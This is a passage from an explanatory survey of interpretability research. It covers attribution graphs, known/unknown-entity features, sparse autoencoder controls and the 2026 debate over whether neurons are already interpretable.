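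Templeton and colleagues tried both methods on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude 3 Sonnet knows the answer, Sacramento, although the prompt mentions neither California nor Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers. For comparison they used Albany, the most likely wrong capital that is a single token. They ablated every active feature, and these five had the largest effects:

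1. Kobe Bryant
2. California
3. Capitals
4. Los Angeles
5. The Los Angeles Lakers

The same five features had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order. They include the intermediate steps a person would expect. Looking only at the most active features would have missed several of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and a second one, the correlation with ablation effects was 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

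The second prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the answer and "happy" as the comparison. The two most influential features were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The most active features, apart from those that respond to the start of any text, included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

The California feature might have mattered only because it is related to Bryant, whatever the question. To check, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to identify the state.

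Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, both methods sometimes picked out features for trivia questions or geography in general. These features may have steered the model towards naming a city at all, instead of ending the sentence with something true but useless, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". On some other prompts, the influential features mostly described the input or output and revealed no interesting steps in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the relevant computation for these prompts happens before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionaries cover.

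Tracing can also support a steering result. Clamping the addition feature made Claude add where it should have multiplied. When Claude is asked to run code that actually contains an addition function, the same feature has one of the ten highest attributions.

### Features for known and unknown names

While the Bryant feature represents one person, other features seem to indicate whether a model can recall any facts about a person at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in two Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They then ranked the features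 by their worst result across the four categories and chose the top ones, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low.

The best known-name and unknown-name features for Gemma 2 2B worked in all four categories. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

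The researchers then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. It sometimes declines to answer such questions and sometimes makes up a fact. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All these interventions were very large, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular, less than half of the original content remains after rescaling.

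A removal experiment gives better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-name direction. Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along this direction $d$. If a component would have added $o$ to the residual stream, it now adds

$$o' = o - (o \cdot d)\,d.$$

The edited model refused far less often, although nobody had steered its activations towards an answer. The edit is broader than ablating one feature because it applies at every layer and token and removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$.

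Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. In later layers, certain attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention part) copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to produce its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, notes that the study tested these features only in English.

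### Attribution graphs

A list of influential features doesn't show the order in which they act. For the Bryant prompt, the California feature might lead to Sacramento through the Lakers feature, or the two might contribute separately. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing such connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

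The method replaces sparse autoencoders with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for every MLP gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest cases.

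To study one prompt, the researchers correct the remaining differences by adding the reconstruction error back at every layer and token, and by holding the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because every input has its own errors.

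An attribution graph shows how the features in this corrected version affect one another. The connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the target per unit of activation. This is the same calculation as before, a slope multiplied by a strength, except that the target can now be another feature as well as an output logit. Within the corrected replacement model, the sum of a feature's incoming connections is exactly its reading before the activation threshold, because the researchers have removed or fixed every other non-linear step.

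The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential features typically makes it about ten times smaller while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of features can remain, so people group those with similar meanings by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, with some direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by clamping groups of features to negative multiples of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is more specific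 than the ablations on the Bryant prompt, because changing only the intermediate step changed the answer to the new state's capital.

### Why Claude declines to name Michael Batkin's sport

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to known and unknown names. The model answered "Basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name.

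In the graph for Batkin, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. They receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect. On the Jordan prompt, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model can name a sport.

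Most of the interventions fitted this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal strengths, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

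The failed intervention seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' result in Gemma 2 2B, where strengthening one unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer even about a well-known basketball player. The two studies used different models, features and intervention strengths, so the difference could come from the models' mechanisms or from the experimental setups.

The most informative case was a mistake the model made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Karpathy's name probably activated the known-name and known-answer features, which suppressed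 the default refusal even though the model lacked the answer. This comes much closer to showing that particular features produced a behaviour than inducing a hallucination by steering would.

Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement, and their published examples come from the successful cases. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended this work, and published the results on Neuronpedia.

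### When a feature in use seems unnecessary

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two features both support the right answer, and together they contribute

$$4 \min(1,\, f_1 + f_2)$$

logits. If both have strength 1, the contribution is 4. Setting either feature to zero leaves it at 4, and setting both to zero removes it entirely. Attribution fails as well, because a small change in either strength has no effect, so both slopes are zero. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

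Backup routes like this may be common. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined. For example, features for Michael Jordan promote the answer "Basketball", and so does a general route from the word "sport" to the names of sports. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider it too strict to count a mechanism as real only if the model's output depends on it.

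Feature splitting has a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If several narrow features share one function, ablating one may change little even though the group is essential. This is why experiments on attribution graphs usually change groups of features together, but a successful experiment on a group doesn't show which of its members matter.

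Both methods also miss features that affect the output by being inactive. On the Jordan prompt, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed. A feature with a strength of zero has an attribution of zero, and ablating it changes nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin prompt, where those features were active.

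### Where a trace breaks off

Reconstruction error appears in an attribution graph as extra points called error nodes. They affect later features, but they have no label and no incoming connections. If a refusal feature has a reading of 5, for instance, 2 might come from a feature for passwords and 3 from error nodes. Together these account for the full reading, but researchers can't explain the 3 from error nodes or trace it back to the prompt.

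The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share was 37%. Unusual prompts are harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

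Another limitation is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The graphs would also miss the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues propose, in which features for unknown names reduce later layers' attention to a name.

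### Comparing the graph with the original model

A graph can match the model's output exactly and still describe a different computation. Researchers call a graph faithful if it identifies the steps that the original model takes. Tests of faithfulness have to use the original model, because a graph derived from the replacement model would match the replacement anyway. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests graphs of an image generator by comparing the effects they predict with the effects of ablating features in the original network.

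Ameisen and colleagues ran such tests on their language models. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same changes to the activations in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but they differed more over the following layers, especially in size. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but were slightly less faithful to the original model.

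The interventions in the case studies are less strict. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a chosen layer at values derived from the graph, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before that layer. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers for an intervention and use the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

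*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that ablating the features and connections in a traced circuit changed output probabilities much more than ablating random ones. This is encouraging, but most randomly chosen features are irrelevant to a given prompt, so a circuit could pass the test even if many of its connections were wrong.

In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identified a reason the method might produce wrong connections. Suppose one MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later one turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful description needs two active features. But a single cross-layer feature that responds to "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the first output and "Austin" to the second. It would reconstruct both outputs perfectly and halve a penalty on the number of active features. The graph would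 then show a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that the model doesn't have.

The paper demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. Its evidence from real language models is preliminary. In those models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. For the Dallas prompt, the California swap supports the route through Texas, but the direct connections from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut or an artifact of the transcoder.

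### Connections in the weights

Attribution graphs apply to one prompt at a time. Liu and Deng instead use the weights to predict what a feature can do on any prompt. Besides comparing features with input and output tokens, they examine how each feature affects attention in the next layer. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and pays most attention where the two match. Multiplying a feature's rescaled direction $\tilde d$ by the head's key weights,

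$$k = \tilde d\, W_K,$$

shows how the feature changes the key of the token on which it is active, and so how much attention later tokens may pay to it. A similar calculation with the query weights shows how the feature changes what its token looks for. Features were most involved in attention in the middle layers. This kind of analysis covers effects that attribution graphs leave out, although it extends only one layer ahead.

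In the ablations that confirmed Liu and Deng's predictions about output tokens, the logit of a feature's main token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The researchers used the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller.

Weights alone can also suggest connections that never matter, because millions of features share one residual stream and two of them can be strongly connected without ever being active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. Counting connections more heavily when both features are often active together removed many of these. But this correction works badly for suppression, because a feature that reliably switches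 another off will rarely be active alongside it. The features for known names suppress the "can't answer" features in this way.

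## Controls: neurons, random directions and untrained models

Researchers who trace an answer to a California feature may not have needed an autoencoder, since a single neuron might have worked just as well. Training an autoencoder might also produce convincing features from an untrained model, or different features on each run. Researchers check these possibilities by replacing one part of the procedure at a time.

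### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of features with the neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron's activity correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. They also had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict the activity of each from its explanation. On average, the features scored as more interpretable.

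The correlations show that most features aren't copies of neurons, but they don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron with one clear meaning can still have a low correlation with a feature for part of its concept. Suppose a neuron is active on every mention of a bridge, a feature is active only on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and bridges in general are mentioned 20 times as often. If the neuron and the feature are each either on or off, their correlation is about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. It falls below 0.3 whenever the neuron's concept is more than about 11 times as common as the feature's. Large dictionaries contain many narrow features, so many of them could fall below 0.3 even if every neuron had one meaning.

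The second comparison is more informative because it used the same method for neurons and features. But its result depends on how well a 2024 language model could explain neurons, and better tools might have improved the explanations of neurons more than those of features.

### An argument that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and later joined the startup Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

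A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two parts,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP, $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second part can be negative, so the activation can be too. The neuron adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a fixed list of numbers, so its positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons does. A neuron that responds to one subject with positive activations and to another with negative ones has two jobs, but each of its poles has only one.

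Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to cases related to those it already detects, and then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, concepts would share a neuron because they rarely interfere with one another, whether or not they are related.

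Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs are responding to something those inputs share. Cammarata, quoted on the blog thezvi, describes a neuron in a frontier language model that was active mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and the Bengali, once translated, was also connected to "pr".

The essay's most controlled evidence comes from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for cars, where larger ones had several for different kinds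 of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, we would expect more mixing in the smaller versions.

Cammarata also withdraws the well-known example that introduced the term superposition, the car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The withdrawal does not affect Elhage and colleagues' evidence from toy models.

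### The cat-and-car neuron after a second look

Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, used an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and car fronts as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

By itself, this would be weak evidence, because people looking for a connection between two things can usually find one. But the description also fits other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. A neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to respond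 to pool tables.

*Head Topics* also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The revised version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is compatible with the neuron having several meanings, provided there is a reason they occur together. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call such a neuron monosemantic.

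Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda found that several of the examples still looked polysemantic and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". *Hindustan Times* reports a further objection that even if researchers can explain part of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that the explanation is complete. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

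Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as one thing. At weak activations, a neuron for the Titanic also responds to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one broad job or as several. For strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but that standard is easier to meet than having one main job.

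### Why the figures from 2023, 2024 and 2026 don't line up

The results seem to show a dramatic improvement, but the studies measured different things.

| Year | Model | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A small one-layer model | How clear a person found each neuron, from 0 to 14 | Median score of 0 |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Whether each neuron was interpretable on the most generous automated measure | 1.7% of neurons |
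| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | How well explanations predicted the activity of 100 features and 100 neurons | Features scored higher |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Whether each of 500 random neurons had one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Whether each neuron pole had one main job | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL results are the easiest to compare because they concern the same 307,200 neurons. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project, in which a language model wrote and tested the explanations. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%. However, both the tools and the standard changed. A neuron for the Titanic can have one main meaning and still score poorly if the explanation doesn't predict how strongly it activates on every passage about ships. Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, also notes that the 1.7% and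 90% figures are not directly comparable.

The 2026 figures in the table don't contradict the 2024 finding that features scored higher than neurons, because the later audits didn't score features. If features also went through an audit that allowed small related offshoots, they might reach 90% or more. Today's language models might also write much better explanations of the Claude 3 Sonnet neurons than Claude 3 Opus did. A fair comparison would use the same model, passages, explainer and standard for both kinds of unit.

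### Other reasons a neuron can look mixed

Methods for detecting superposition can also count a repeated word as a mixture of concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that is active on text about lenders and on text about riversides. A standard measure would count this as two unrelated concepts compressed into one neuron, but the neuron may just be responding to the word "bank". They find that shared word forms account for some of the apparent superposition.

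A neuron's effect may also be clearer than its inputs suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the name "John", since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

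Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases rather than neurons, and it measures what neurons output rather than what activates them, so it can't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Both results do suggest that arbitrary mixtures of concepts are uncommon. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

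### Testing neurons by experiment

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on the output came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations. But the intervention can't show that weak activations are individually unimportant for every behaviour, since an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare prompt.

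Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons and other components caused each neuron to activate and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method is a less subjective way to decide whether two uses belong together than asking someone whether Colorado and tornadoes are related. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

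They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model given the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with features, a description that is too broad can easily pass this test.

The other two tests are harder. In one, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored. In the other, they used the descriptions to help write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, although, as with features, the strongest example can come from a small part of what the neuron responds to.

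All of these tests need a comparison with random directions. In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns along random directions about as often as in neurons, so a readable set of top examples isn't evidence that neurons are special. The choice of text also matters, because descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail in unexpected situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in those situations.

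### How many neurons a model needs for one token

The results on weak activations came from one model. To test whether they hold more widely, another group later measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9% (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, and in Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still increased.

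| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the same family have a target of 10 to 150 active features. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction may raise the loss by more than 2.9%. Still, an explanation with thousands of parts is hard to use, so someone might prefer features even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

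The result for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons the researchers count. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts that the router chose, and left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of taking the strongest in each layer, 12% were enough.

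The router may partly explain why expert neurons seem unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens. Researchers usually measure selectivity only on the tokens that the router sends to a neuron's expert, which may already be similar. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The test did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

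Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion more favourable to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and use neurons to trace circuits. Both results can be right, because explaining one behaviour may take few neurons even if the model needs a great many to predict ordinary text. In the attribution graph for Dallas, for instance, most of what the model has learned about language is irrelevant to predicting Austin.

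If neurons are as clear as Goodfire's researchers think, the original reason for training sparse autoencoders is weaker, but that doesn't invalidate features that have passed their own tests. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in six languages, whether or not it corresponds to a few readable neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Another control replaces the language model with one whose weights are random. Researchers run text through this untrained model, train an autoencoder on its activations, and label and score the features in the usual way. Since the model has learned nothing, any interpretable features cannot reflect learned computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that average scores for trained and untrained models were similar in several settings, so these scores do not necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure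 that exists without training.

Even an untrained model gives every token its own random vector, nearly perpendicular to the others, and this vector remains in the residual stream. An autoencoder could easily learn a feature that is active only on "bridge". A language model would label it "the word 'bridge'", and that label would predict the feature's activity almost perfectly.

The untrained model provides a baseline for simple features. If a feature responds to one word, a high label score isn't evidence that training gave the language model a concept. More complicated structure may also come from the text itself, because words about the same subject tend to occur together and a random network can preserve some of that pattern.

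It is much harder to see how an untrained model could produce some of the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. An untrained model represents Greek and Japanese tokens with unrelated random lists of numbers, so there is no reason for one feature to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in both languages. There is also no reason for that feature to respond to photographs of the bridge, or for another to respond to addition in code, which depends on the model following what a program does. Steering also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, because strengthening a feature in an untrained model can't make it write sensible text about anything.

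So the control casts doubt on average label scores, not on every feature. Two dictionaries can have the same average even if one contains mostly features for single words and the other contains many features for concepts that hold across languages. A better comparison would run the harder tests on both models' features and report how many pass.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and make part of the autoencoder random. Unlike controls that use an untrained language model, this one tests how much the autoencoder's own training adds, because the activations still contain whatever the language model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found such baselines competitive on several common measures.

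A partly random autoencoder could do well on detection tests. Suppose researchers fix every decoder direction at random and train only the encoder. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, even the closest of 65,000 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction for a given concept, so the dictionary contains almost nothing that resembles the model's own directions. But the encoder can still learn weights that detect the concept, and the feature will then be active on the right texts. Detection tests use only this activity, so they can't reveal that the decoder direction is arbitrary.

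With random encoder weights instead, a feature's strongest examples could still resemble one another, as they did along random directions in BERT.

If such autoencoders scored highly, a good label would be weak evidence that an autoencoder has found one of the model's own directions, though it could still describe when the feature is active. An experiment on the output can test the direction separately, but it also needs random baselines, because a partly random autoencoder may have enough useful directions to do well on a lenient editing test. A test that predicts one specific wrong answer, like the addition experiment, is much harder to pass by chance.

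### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder's weights start at random values, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different dictionaries. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, cite several studies in which separate runs gave different dictionaries and different descriptions of the same activations. To measure how similar two dictionaries are, researchers can pair each feature in one with the feature closest in direction in the other, then count the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

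A feature that appears in only one run might be an accident of training, or it might represent a real concept that the other run's dictionary had no room for. Suppose ten equally common concepts compete for the last four places in a dictionary, and each run picks four of them at random. Two runs will share an average of 1.6 of these concepts, so only 40% of these features recur, although all of them are real. Something similar probably happens with rare concepts, such as the London boroughs, in large dictionaries.

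Feature splitting can also differ between runs. Comparing features one by one would then show several mismatches, even if both dictionaries preserved the same information.

Some researchers have proposed consistency between training runs as a standard for dictionaries. This would make results easier to reproduce, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning. A feature for the word "bridge" might recur in every run on an untrained model, and a mistake that an autoencoder's design consistently causes would also recur in every run.

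Dependence on the seed matters less for an individual feature than for a list of everything a model represents. If strengthening the insecure-code feature reliably produces security flaws, it does so even when a second dictionary has no such feature. But researchers can't treat the number of features in a dictionary as the number of concepts in the model.

### How the autoencoder's design affects the directions

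Even the angles between features can depend on the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams show this for a simple design with no biases, in which each feature uses the same direction of length one for its encoder and decoder. Suppose two features are active, so that the activations are $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, and the cosine between their directions is $\rho$. The encoder's reading for the first feature is

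$$d_1 \cdot (z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2) = z_1 + \rho z_2.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the second feature has strength 2, the reading for the first is 0.6 too high. The simple design can avoid this error only by making the two directions perpendicular. A design with a bias could subtract 0.6, and one with separate encoder weights could read the first feature without picking up the second. Training therefore pushes features that are often active together towards perpendicular directions more strongly in the simple design than in the others.

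Costa and Tolooshams confirmed these differences in autoencoders for Pythia-160M and found similar patterns in some trained on pictures of handwritten digits. To measure the interaction between two features, they use

$$I_{12} = \rho\,\pi\,M,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs on which both features are active and $M$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 don't interact at all if they are never active together. Two with a cosine of only 0.05 can interact a good deal if they are often active together and strong.

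So in a map of neighbouring features, such as those around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the exact distances may partly reflect the design Templeton and colleagues chose.

### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model to compare with the dictionary, so researchers test autoencoders on artificial data. They choose a set of directions, add them together in random combinations, train an autoencoder on the results and count how many of the original directions it recovers.

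Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind with 128 true features. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine between its true and learned directions was at least 0.9, an angle of at most about 26 degrees. A TopK autoencoder with 20 active features per input recovered 98.4% of them, or 126. With 50 active features, it recovered only 23.4%, or 30.

A smaller example shows how a wrong setting can produce the wrong features without harming the reconstruction. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. If the autoencoder has two features and can use only one per input, it must learn the true directions to reconstruct every input perfectly. If it can use both at once, it can also learn (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). Adding 1.73 units of the first to 1 unit of the second then gives (1, 0), apart from rounding, and swapping the amounts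 gives (0, 1). The reconstruction is still perfect, but each learned direction has a cosine of only 0.87 with the nearest true one, so neither true direction counts as recovered under the 0.9 standard.

The same experiment tested Group Bias Adaptation, a method that aims to cover a chosen range of activation frequencies. It recovered all the features when the range covered the frequencies in the data, but only five (3.9%) when the range was wrong. A method's results can therefore depend heavily on whether its assumptions match the data.

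Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that these results don't rank the methods for use on language. Real activations may have a different structure, and their concepts aren't equally easy to separate and may not be single directions. The results are still a reason for caution when training a dictionary, because the settings that give the best reconstruction may not recover the most real features. Researchers also don't know how many concepts are active on a real token, and the number presumably varies.

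### Concepts that don't fit on a line

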